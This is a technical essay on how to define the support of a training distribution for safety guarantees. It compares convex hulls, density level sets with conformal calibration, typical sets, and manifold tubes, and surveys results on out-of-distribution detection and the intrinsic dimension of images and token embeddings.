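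A few numbers are enough to preserve the accuracy, which is a real finding. The hull percentages are a weaker one, because they are close to what the number of units alone would produce. With 50,000 training points, a typical Gaussian draw in 8 dimensions is very probably in the hull, since about 11,000 points guarantee it an even chance. In 16 dimensions, the number needed for an even chance is between 16,000 and 1.5 million. Balestriero and colleagues' random projections, which involve no learning, put 81 to 89% of test images in the hull with 10 coordinates and 12 to 48% with 20. An experimenter can therefore get interpolation by choosing a bottleneck of 8 units, or extrapolation by choosing a wider one.

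The percentages also depend on how the autoencoder happens to arrange its codes. Suppose a bottleneck has two units, u and v, the training images have the codes (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a test image has the code (0, 0). The test code is halfway between the training codes and so in their convex hull. Now let the encoder output v + u² in place of v, and let the decoder first subtract u². All reconstructions and classifications stay the same. But the training codes are now (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the test code is still (0, 0), so it is outside their hull.

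This can happen more generally, because in two or more dimensions a continuous and reversible change of code can move any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. With a flexible enough encoder and decoder, the same test images could all be inside the hull or all outside it, without any change in what the network does.

Bonnasse-Gahot argues that the 128-unit layer is misleading, using a similar example in which the responses of two neurons re-encode positions along a line. The example is correct, but it does not show that the lower-dimensional code gives the right answer.

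Balestriero and colleagues warn against low-dimensional pictures for this reason. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is in the convex hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight standard methods. The resulting pictures did not show that every point was a corner.

A convex hull in a bottleneck's code space would also be a doubtful accept set for a guarantee. It would accept every input whose code falls inside the hull, including inputs that differ from the training images only in ways the bottleneck discards. This can happen even when the code preserves accuracy on ordinary test images.

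### Distance predicts errors better than membership

Bonnasse-Gahot's other experiment is more useful because it compares inputs inside the hull with inputs outside it. With 16 units, about half the test images fall inside, so he could test whether being in the hull or being close to a training image matters more for correct classification. He fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from both factors and their interaction.

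Distance to the nearest training image was the main factor. Correctly classified images were closer to the training set than misclassified ones, both inside and outside the hull. Being in the hull also helped somewhat for the MNIST networks that he reports in most detail, but not reliably across the other networks and datasets. The effect of distance was more consistent, appearing in both the 128-unit layer and the bottleneck and with several distance measures. The exception was a group of networks that classified CIFAR-10 poorly, for which some measures gave different results.

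The result is a correlation between distance and error among ordinary test images. A sloppily written 4 may be far from the training images and also hard for anyone to read, so the distance may not cause the error. The experiment also used only inputs from the two datasets, but a safety guarantee has to cover other inputs too.

For data with fewer dimensions, there is some evidence in favour of the hull. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three standard classifiers on 109 public datasets, which had between 2 and 3,758 input variables. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. All three classifiers did better inside the hull than outside it:

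| Classifier | Average F1 inside the hull | Average F1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The gaps are modest, and distance may account for some of them. Bonnasse-Gahot found that points in the hull are on average closer to the training set. Barbiero and colleagues did not compare points at equal distances, though they note that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull, near known data, than on a point inside it where the data are sparse.

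Bonnasse-Gahot sees his results as support for a view that François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, set out in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). Chollet calls what deep networks do "local generalization", meaning that the mapping they learn "quickly stops making sense if new inputs differ even slightly" from the training data. He contrasts this with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can deal with situations they have never experienced using little or no new data. A later edition of his textbook keeps the distinction in the chapter *The future of AI*, which describes deep-learning models as big parametric curves fitted to large datasets.

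Chollet's view and the hull result are compatible, because an input can be outside the hull and still close to training data, as every new point on a densely sampled circle is. The hull result refutes the idea that the hull marks the region where a model is accurate. It leaves open whether accuracy falls with distance from the data, because it counts both a test image just outside the hull and a picture of random noise as extrapolation, regardless of how far each is from the data.

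Chollet's claim is hard to assess because "slightly" means little until someone chooses a measure of distance. Measured in pixels, the claim is too strong in one respect, since networks correctly classify most CIFAR-10 test images even though the average one is 25 brightness levels per number away from the hull and farther still from any single training image. It is also too weak, because some changes too small for a person to see make a network misclassify an image it had right. Yousefzadeh adds that moving a cat across the picture or changing the background can shift an image a long way in pixel distance without changing what it shows.

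### The hull also contains gaps in the data

Besides leaving out nearly all new data, the hull can include inputs that do not resemble any data. Suppose one training picture shows the runway's centreline to the left of the aircraft and another shows it to the right. Their average is in the hull by definition, and it shows two faint centrelines. No training picture looks like this, and the training labels do not determine what position the network should report for it.

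The same thing happens whenever the data form separate clusters. For example, two standard Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions might have centres 40 apart and 260 training points each. By Wendel's formula, the hull of each cluster's points contains that cluster's centre with a probability of about 99.99%. When both do, the hull of all 520 points contains both centres and therefore the point halfway between them.

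That midpoint is at a distance of 20 from either centre, whereas nearly all draws are within 12 of their own centre. The midpoint is typically about 22 from a training point, while a fresh draw is typically about 14 from the training points in its own cluster. Yet the midpoint is in the hull and the fresh draw is almost certainly outside it, even though the probability density is typically nearly 10^65 times as high at the fresh draw.

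## Support as the region of high probability density

In the two-cluster example, the convex hull accepts the empty midpoint and rejects the fresh draw. An accept set based on density gets both right. A density level set contains every input whose probability density is at least a chosen threshold λ:

*S = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}.*

The definition requires the training distribution to have a density, which it lacks if the data lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension. Engineers usually choose λ so that S has a particular probability, such as 95%. (Level sets also appear in control theory, where some methods steer a system so that it never leaves one.)

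Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many sets have a probability of 95%. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, these include the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, all values above −1.645, and all values more than 0.063 away from zero. The first is the level set, which is also the shortest of the sets with this probability.

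In general, a level set with probability 1 − α is a minimum-volume set, meaning that no other set with the same probability has a smaller volume. Any other set with that probability must replace some points of the level set, where the density is at least λ, with points where the density is below λ, which take up more volume for the same probability. A minimum-volume set is a sensible target because it contains the required share of the training distribution and as little else as possible.

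### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Nobody knows the true density of camera images, so engineers fit a density model, a program that computes an estimate p̂(x) for any image x. They can then build an accept set in four steps:

1. Split the training images at random into two parts, and fit p̂ to one of them.
2. Compute p̂ for the n images in the other part, and sort these scores.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
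4. Accept a new image if its score is at least the threshold.

With α = 5% and n = 999, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score. Suppose a new image comes from the same distribution as the others. The density model used neither this image nor the 999 held-out ones, so the 1,000 scores are exchangeable: every order of them is equally likely. The new score therefore has the same chance of being the lowest, the second lowest, and so on. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the 50 lowest, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. (Ties can only make acceptance more likely.)

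This procedure is called conformal calibration, and it accepts a fresh draw with probability at least 1 − α whatever the density model. Scoring images by their average brightness, or even at random, would achieve the same 95%. The images used to set the threshold must be held out from training, because if p̂ had memorised them, they would score far higher than any fresh image and the threshold would reject almost everything.

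The 95% acceptance rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 images in each set, the true rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The 95% is also an average over conditions, so if 3% of the images come from night flights, the accept set can reject all of them and still accept 95% overall. Exchangeability can also fail, because successive frames from one flight are nearly identical. The engineers should therefore split the data by flight rather than by frame, which leaves them with far fewer independent scores.

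Within these limits, conformal calibration controls the deficit, the part of the training distribution that the accept set wrongly leaves out. It does not control the excess, because the proof involves only inputs from the training distribution. With the random number generator as the score, the monitor would accept about 95% of both images of snow-covered runways and images of pure static.

### Why the training data do not reveal the excess

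Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analyse the excess for language models in *Local Support Learning*. A model trained further on a new task tends to lose some of its earlier abilities. Ben-Kish and colleagues put the new learning in additional weights, which a gate switches on only for inputs that resemble the new task's data. The inputs that switch the weights on form an accept set, and its excess is the region outside the new data where the additional weights can disturb the model's behaviour.

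In one formalization, a gate should ideally accept exactly the topological support of the training distribution, and the density is assumed to be at least some c > 0 everywhere on it. A training objective is an average of losses over the training distribution. The region outside the support has zero probability, so accepting any part of it doesn't change the average. Two gates can therefore have the same training loss even though one accepts large regions without data, and held-out data from the same distribution can't distinguish them either.

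Their simplest example has data spread evenly over two intervals, [−3, −2] and [2, 3]. If the density model is a single Gaussian, the best fit with unlimited data has mean 0 and variance 19/3, so its density is highest at 0, in the middle of the gap. Any level set that covers both intervals also covers the gap between them. If conformal calibration sets the threshold at α = 5%, the accept set runs from −2.95 to 2.95. It accepts exactly the intended 95% of fresh draws, but about two thirds of its length lies in the gap, where there is no data.

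A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. In another of their examples, the data are uniform on [0, 1], and two candidate models both have density 0.9 on that interval, so no sample from the training distribution can distinguish them. The first model spreads the remaining 10% of its probability over [2, 6] at a density of 0.025, and the second concentrates it on [7, 8] at a density of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, the first model accepts only [0, 1], while the second also accepts [7, 8].

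Ben-Kish and colleagues also show what would control the excess. Let τ be the threshold, and add up the absolute difference between p̂ and the true density over the whole input space. In the excess, the true density is zero and p̂ is at least τ, so each unit of volume adds at least τ to the total. Therefore,

*volume of the excess ≤ (total absolute difference between p̂ and p) / τ.*

If an unfamiliar distribution has a density of at most M, a sample from it lands in the excess with probability at most M times that volume. Using this bound requires an upper limit on the difference between p̂ and the true density. In the example with the gap, the fitted Gaussian puts about four fifths of its probability where there are no data, most of it in the gap, and more data do not reduce this share.

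One could instead train a classifier to separate the data from counterexamples. If the counterexamples are uniformly random inputs, the ideal classifier recovers the support exactly. But in high dimensions hardly any random inputs land near the data, so a classifier could separate runway pictures from random pixels perfectly just by detecting static. It would then accept a picture of a snow-covered runway even if the training data contained none. If the counterexamples come from a known source, the classifier may still accept other inputs outside the support. For example, with data on [0, 1] and counterexamples on [2, 3], a classifier that accepts everything below 1.5 makes no training errors but also accepts every negative number.

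### Impossibility results for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any procedure could overcome this. In their setting, an algorithm trains a detector on draws from one distribution. The detector then has to classify inputs from a mixture of that distribution and an unfamiliar one, about which the training data contain no information. Detection is learnable for a family of such pairs if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest its class of detectors allows as the training set grows. The same rate must hold for every pair in the family and every share of unfamiliar inputs.

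They prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all pairs, except in trivial cases where the detectors offer no real choice. The obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts inputs in the overlap, between 0.5 and 1, and makes errors on 5% of all inputs. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best detector rejects the overlap and has the same error rate, while one that accepts it is wrong 45% of the time. The training data contain no information about the share of unfamiliar inputs, so no algorithm can come close to the best error in both cases.

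Fang and colleagues show that, even when the two supports are disjoint, detection is unlearnable for any class of detectors that meets three conditions: every input is rejected by some detector in the class, the number of inputs that a detector can accept has no upper limit, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite one. Such a class can't produce every shape of accept set, so for some pairs of distributions, no detector in it classifies both correctly. The best compromise again depends on the unknown share.

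Fang and colleagues find that, for fully connected networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets this condition. The runway camera, with 128 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel, can produce about 10^308 different images. But without an assumption that connects one image to its neighbours, an algorithm can safely accept only the images in the training set.

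Dropping the threshold does not help, because Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

These theorems show that a detector needs assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, not that detection fails for any particular pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are enough. They use a weaker requirement for learnability, under which the amount of data needed may differ from one pair of distributions to the next. Disjoint supports alone are still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if the supports are at least a fixed distance τ apart, or if they are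 disjoint and one of the two densities can't change too abruptly.

Their basic procedure accepts an input only if no pair of distributions consistent with the data and the assumptions would make it unfamiliar. If the two distributions' supports are at least τ apart, the accept set is all inputs within τ of a training input. If the training distribution has a density and a convex support, the same procedure gives the convex hull of the training set. The hull is justified under that assumption, but collecting enough data to fill it is infeasible in high dimensions.

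### The dense centre and the typical set

Even when the density is known exactly, the region where it is highest can contain almost no samples. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the density at the centre is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times the density at the typical radius of 10. Samples still almost never fall within a distance of 5 from the centre, because probability is density times volume, and the ball of radius 5 has only about 10^−30 of the volume of the ball of radius 10.

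The level set that contains 95% of the draws is a ball of radius 11.2, so it includes the centre. Minimising the set's volume does not exclude the centre, because removing the ball of radius 5 would reduce that volume by a fraction of only about 10^−35. For images, the centre is the average picture. The average of thousands of runway photographs is a blur that no camera would produce, but a Gaussian fitted to them gives that blur the highest density.

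The usual fix is to define support as the typical set, an approach Le Lan and Dinh describe along with its flaws. The typical set contains inputs whose log-density is close to the average log-density of the training distribution, so it excludes inputs whose density is too high or too low. In the Gaussian example, the log-density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the typical set is a shell. A shell with radii from about 8.6 to 11.4 contains 95% of the draws and excludes the centre.

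Whether an input is in the typical set of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian depends only on its distance from the origin. The point with 10 as its first coordinate and 0 as the other 99 is at the typical radius, so it is in the typical set. A real draw would almost never look like it, because the chance that any of the 100 coordinates is at least ten standard deviations from zero is about 1.5 × 10^−21.

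The theory behind typical sets is also about sequences. A sequence of N independent draws is typical if its average log-density is within ε of the expected value, and as N grows, nearly every sequence becomes typical. A monitor that scores one image at a time has N = 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee. In the Gaussian example, the 100 independent coordinates can be treated as the long sequence, but the pixels of a photograph are not independent.

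Rejecting the centre may not even be right. The centre is typically 10 away from a training point, whereas a fresh draw is typically about 14 away. If the target varies smoothly, a model could be more accurate at the centre than on ordinary inputs. Density and typicality don't depend on the labels, so they can't be used to determine whether the model is accurate there.

### Level sets depend on the encoding

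Suppose one engineer records the logarithm of the light reaching a sensor, and these values follow a standard Gaussian with density p. Her 95% level set runs from −1.96 to 1.96, or from 0.14 to 7.1 in units of light. A colleague records the light itself. His density at light level y is p(log y)/y, because a change of variables divides the density by the slope of the conversion from log light to light. Dividing by y gives darker images a higher density, so his 95% level set runs from 0.026 to 5.2.

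| Light level | Logarithm | Accept set from logarithms | Accept set from light levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.0 | rejected | accepted |
| 1 | 0 | accepted | accepted |
| 6 | 1.8 | accepted | rejected |

Both engineers know the density exactly, and each accepts a set that contains 95% of fresh draws. Each set is the shortest possible in its own units. The sets differ because which one is shortest depends on how length is measured, and the data do not determine which measure to use.

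Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, whether an input counts as anomalous should not change under a continuous and reversible re-encoding. They show that density violates this principle. If each value in one dimension is replaced by the fraction of the distribution below it, the new values are uniform between 0 and 1. The density is then 1 everywhere, so no density threshold can separate one input from another. A similar construction works in any number of dimensions, provided that the density is positive on a convex region. Testing for membership in the typical set can't separate inputs either, because every input now has exactly the average log-density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) makes the same point about searches for unusual events at low density. After such a change of coordinates, the density of ordinary events has no low region left to search.

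For almost any ranking of inputs, Le Lan and Dinh construct an encoding in which ordering the inputs by density gives that ranking. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the encoded data follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, is therefore not enough to make the density of an individual input meaningful.

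Ordinary encodings can also mislead density models. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all close to black and about one in a thousand white. The black pixels are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times as large as the region containing the white ones, so the two have equal density. A level set with a perfect density model therefore includes the white pixels, which stand out to any viewer, and excludes only a rare shade of dark grey that looks almost the same as black.

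Conformal calibration still works in every encoding because the acceptance rate for fresh draws does not depend on the score. The encoding determines which 5% of those draws the monitor rejects and which unfamiliar inputs it accepts.

Dividing the training density by a second, background density removes the dependence on how inputs are encoded. Re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor at each input, so their ratio stays the same. An ordinary level set is the special case in which the background is uniform in whatever units the engineer uses. Le Lan and Dinh prefer an explicit background because it makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to guess how unfamiliar inputs are distributed.

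### Models that prefer house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported the practical failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), before most of this theory was developed. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Glow is a reversible neural network, so its density can be computed exactly. They reported the result in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density.

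The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave the house numbers a density higher by a factor of roughly 10^994. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images would also accept most of the house numbers. Two other types of density model showed the same effect, and it also appeared when the researchers trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on MNIST digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

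For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the location and variance of the two sets of images. The Gaussian example shows how this can happen. In 100 dimensions, data with the same centre as the training distribution but half the spread would lie at a radius of about 5. The density there is e^37.5 times as high as at a typical training point, although training draws almost never come that close to the centre.

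Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blame estimation error. They assume that photographs of animals and of house numbers have disjoint supports, so the true density of animal photographs is zero at a house number, and any model that assigns it a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. This objection seems weak for these two collections, because with slight noise the true density at an image far from all the photographs would be positive but tiny, as it is for the half-range image in the runway example. Estimation error is a plausible explanation here, though nobody has the true density to check it against. Even if it is correct, level sets would still not define support reliably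 in general, because the re-encoding problem affects a perfect model too.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) examines why these models almost never generate the simple images to which they give such high densities. It proposes that the density peaks sharply around simple images, but that these images occupy a region of low intrinsic dimension and negligible volume. For example, a one-dimensional density of 1,000 on an interval one millionth wide gives that interval a probability of only 0.1%. The paper's detection method accepts an image only if its density is high and the model's estimated intrinsic dimension near the image is large. This method matched or beat other detectors built on the same types of model.

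Other repairs have had mixed results. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the AUROC for three of them. The input complexity score corrects the density for how simple the image is, and frequency regularisation is the paper's own method.

| Unfamiliar images | Density alone | Input complexity | Frequency regularisation |
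|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.887 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

Density alone ranks MNIST digits above clothing most of the time but detects noise perfectly. Correcting for complexity fixes the problem with digits but lowers noise detection to chance level. Frequency regularisation does well in all four rows, but a good average over the chosen collections does not bound the excess for others. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because the benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar data.

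*Local Support Learning* still uses density, but estimates it on a language model's internal activations instead of on raw inputs. Each of its gates compares two mixtures of Gaussians, one fitted to the new task's data and the other to a small sample of general text, and opens where the new task's density is higher. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this kind of comparison with a background density. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the gates outperformed an ordinary neural classifier trained for the same purpose.

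Even so, the gates opened on about 16% of tokens (words or parts of words) from tasks outside the new data. Averaging each gate's decisions over successive tokens reduced this to 5%, since a text rarely changes subject from one word to the next. Without the averaging, the model still retained 96.6% of its earlier performance, so the errors did little harm in that application. At the 16% rate, a runway monitor checking 20 unfamiliar images a second would accept about three of them every second.

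## Support as a manifold and its surroundings

A density level set depends on how probable each input is, but support can be defined more simply by where the data lie. Runway images change when the aircraft moves sideways or turns, or when the light changes, and each of these changes traces a path through the space of all images. If a few such changes account for every difference between images, the data form a curved surface in a space of much higher dimension. The accept set could then be that surface and everything close to it.

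Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. Near each of its points, a d-dimensional manifold looks like a smoothly bent piece of d-dimensional flat space. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a doughnut, or torus, is a two-dimensional one. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on a manifold of far lower dimension than the number of coordinates. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by assuming that the training distribution gives probability 1 to a closed, bounded manifold without edges that is smooth enough to differentiate four times. It also assumes that the density along the manifold is positive everywhere, so the manifold is the topological support. Runway images break the condition that the manifold has no edges, because the aircraft's position stops at the edge of the runway and so the surface of images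 has an edge too.

### Tubes and reach

The accept set can't be the surface alone, because the surface has zero volume and even the slightest independent noise in every pixel moves an image off it with probability 1. A formula for the surface may also extend past the data. For example, the earlier runway renderer, which computes an image from four numbers, can draw an image for positions far beyond the runway's edge.

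The usual remedy for noise is a tube, which contains every input within a distance δ of the manifold M:

*S = {x : distance from x to M ≤ δ}.*

The reach of the manifold determines how wide a tube can usefully be. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) defines the reach as the largest distance within which every input has a single nearest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from all its points. Two parallel sheets 0.6 apart have reach 0.3. Within the reach, an engineer can compare the network's output at x with the true label at the nearest point on the manifold, but farther out x may have several nearest points with different labels.

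Image surfaces can have a small reach. Suppose a white dot one pixel wide moves along a row of black pixels, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. When the dot is between two pixels, they share its brightness, so the image moves in a straight line from one corner of a simplex to the next. The path turns sharply at each corner, so the reach is zero. Lens blur would round off the corners, but images of the dot at two distant positions would still be at most √2 apart, so the reach would be at most about 0.7.

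Noise can easily exceed that. A photograph with 150,528 values, each with noise of 1% of the brightness range, lies about 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9, from its clean version, so a tube needs a radius of about 3.9 to contain it. The same tube contains any clean image in which 15 values have changed from black to white, which is enough to show a small object on a distant runway. That change moves the image by √15, or just under 3.9.

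Like other accept sets based on distance, the tube depends on the units. If we multiply one pixel's values by ten, the tube allows only a tenth as much change in that pixel's original value as before.

### Balls around the training points

Nobody has a formula for the surface of real images, so engineers have to estimate it from the training set. Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed a simple estimate in 1980, as a way to detect abnormal behaviour. They place a ball of radius r around every training point and accept whatever falls in at least one ball. Testing membership takes one distance calculation per training point, and it requires no knowledge of the manifold's dimension. (An error bound inside each ball needs a further assumption about how fast errors can change.)

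The quality of this estimate depends on the covering radius h, the largest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest training point. If x is within δ of a point z on the manifold, some training point is within h of z and therefore within δ + h of x. So the balls of radius δ + h around the training points cover the tube of radius δ. They also stay inside the tube of radius δ + h, because their centres are on the manifold. When h is small, the balls closely approximate the true tube.

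Chen and Slepčev (2026), in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, give the rate at which h shrinks with n independent training points. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

*(log n / n)^(1/d),*

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The ambient dimension does not appear in the exponent.

The reasoning resembles the problem of collecting a full set of cards. About 1/h^d patches of width h cover the manifold. If the density is bounded below, each patch has probability at least c·h^d for some constant c, so the probability that all n training points miss it is at most about e^(−c·n·h^d). To leave no patch empty, n·h^d has to grow like log n. The lower bound on density is essential. If only one flight in a million takes place under snow, a training set of 1,000 flights will probably leave that part of the surface uncovered. Chen and Slepčev also assume that the manifold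 is smooth and compact with positive reach, and that the training points lie exactly on it, which noisy images do not.

The difficulty of estimating the distribution along the manifold depends on dimension in a similar way. Stéphanovitch constructs an estimator that, up to logarithmic factors, achieves the best possible rate on smooth manifolds without edges when the density is bounded away from zero. The exponent again involves only the intrinsic dimension d, though the constants can depend on the ambient one. If the density has two derivatives and error is measured by comparing the averages of functions with bounded slope, the error after n samples shrinks like n^(−3/(4+d)). Halving the error takes 8 times as much data when d is 5 and about 1,000 times as much when d is 26.

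### The cost of covering, and what the balls let in

Using the intrinsic dimension instead of the ambient one greatly reduces the number of points needed to cover the support, but that number still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. If a cube of side 1 is divided into cells of side 0.1, there are 10^5 cells in 5 dimensions and 10^26 in 26. A million training points could put one point in each cell of side 0.06 in 5 dimensions, but in 26 dimensions the cells would need sides of 0.59, more than half the width of the cube. Halving the covering radius in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as much data, which is 32 times as much in 5 dimensions and 67 million times as much in 26.

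Smoothness can reduce the number of training points needed. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring training points might be 0.1 apart, but the straight line between them is never more than about 0.00125 from the circle. A method that fits a smooth surface through the points can therefore locate the manifold much more accurately than the balls can. In Chen and Slepčev's experiments on d-dimensional tori, a neural network that fits such a surface needed 30 training points for d = 1 and 4,829 for d = 5 to bring the average error below 0.02. Their fitted formula for the number of points, 9.0 × 3.6^d, would give about 3 × 10^15 at d = 26. Photographs are likely to form a far less regular shape than a torus.

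Even with too few training points, engineers can make the balls around them large enough to accept new data, for example by conformal calibration on held-out distances. But in high dimensions, distances between random points are nearly equal, so a radius large enough to accept new data also accepts many other points.

Two draws from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions are typically √2,000, or about 45, apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. Even with a million training points, the nearest one to a fresh draw is about 41 away. Balls of radius 42 around the training points contain nearly every fresh draw. They also contain the centre of the distribution, which is about 32 from each training point, and every point within 27 of the centre, where draws practically never occur. Adding noise with 1.25 times the data's standard deviation to a training point moves it by about 40, so the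 noisy point also stays inside a ball.

In 26 dimensions, the nearest of a million training points is about 3.3 from a new sample, while a typical training point is 7.2 away. Nearness is therefore more informative there than in higher dimensions, and the usefulness of the definition depends on how low the intrinsic dimension of real data is.

### Evidence that real data lie on manifolds

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image collections. On a d-dimensional surface with even density, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^d, so if doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 8, the dimension is 3. The estimator uses this relationship to compare the distances from each image to its k nearest neighbours, and averages over images. The ranges below come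 from k between 3 and 20.

| Collection | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on synthetic dog pictures, letting only 10 of the image generator's 128 input numbers vary, and got estimates near 10. They also found that classifiers needed more training images when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but that enlarging the images without adding variation made little difference.

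This is good evidence that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. It is weaker evidence that they lie on a smooth surface, because the estimator assumes such a surface and returns a number even if there isn't one. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the images lie on or near a manifold. For every collection in the table, the largest estimate is more than one and a half times the smallest, which makes a large difference to 1/h^d. The dimension also depends on scale. At distances smaller than the sensor noise, the data spread in every direction, so their dimension is the number of pixels.

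A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems wrong for images, since drawing an 8 involves more choices than drawing a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class. They applied the same estimator to each class and found a wide range of dimensions in every dataset except SVHN.

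Their evidence that the manifolds are separate is indirect. Many image generators feed random numbers from a connected region into a continuous function, and Brown and colleagues prove that the outputs of such a generator have connected support. If the real images form separate pieces, the generator must also produce images that belong to none of them, such as one halfway between a 2 and an 8. Any proof that covers all of a generator's outputs covers these in-between images too. To test whether the real images form separate pieces, Brown and colleagues compared one generator for all classes with a separate generator for each class, using the same total amount of computation. They scored the generated images by their distance from real ones, so lower scores are better.

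| Collection | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Separate generators did clearly better on three of the five datasets. On SVHN the differences are within the noise, and Brown and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class. The random groups rule out the larger number of parameters as the explanation, but not the possibility that a single class is easier to learn than a mixture, even if the classes touch. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites the result as evidence for separate manifolds.

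Balls around training points work without any change when the support consists of separate manifolds. The reach is a greater problem, because it is at most half the smallest gap between any two of them. Some handwritten 4s look almost like 9s, so a tube around the digits would have to be very thin for each input in it to have only one nearest point on the manifolds.

The hypothesis looks less secure for language models, which represent each token as a vector. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these vectors lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a distance r. On a smooth manifold, the logarithm of this count rises linearly with the logarithm of r, with a slope equal to the manifold's dimension. A statistically significant change in slope therefore counts against the hypothesis.

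Violations appeared at 68 of GPT2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma7B's 32,016, 40 of Mistral7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia6.9B's 50,254. This is about one token in 1,000, which is also the test's significance level, so the counts alone are weak evidence. The lowest p-values are stronger evidence, because they are below one in a million in all four models even after correcting for the number of tests. The estimated dimension varies greatly within a model. At short range, it is 20 or less for a quarter of GPT2's tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

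The test can reject only manifolds whose reach exceeds a value that Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots, so a more sharply curved manifold could still fit. The finding also has limited bearing on accept sets, because a language model's tokens all come from a fixed list. Only their sequence can be unfamiliar, and the test did not examine sequences.

### Learning the surface without learning the distribution

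If a manifold exists, a generative model may learn its shape well before it learns how the data are distributed along it. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn the score: the direction in which the log-density of noisy data rises fastest. Li and colleagues show that, when the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the log-density at a point x near the manifold is approximately

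*−(distance from x to M)² / (2σ²) + log p(nearest point on M) + curvature term + constant.*

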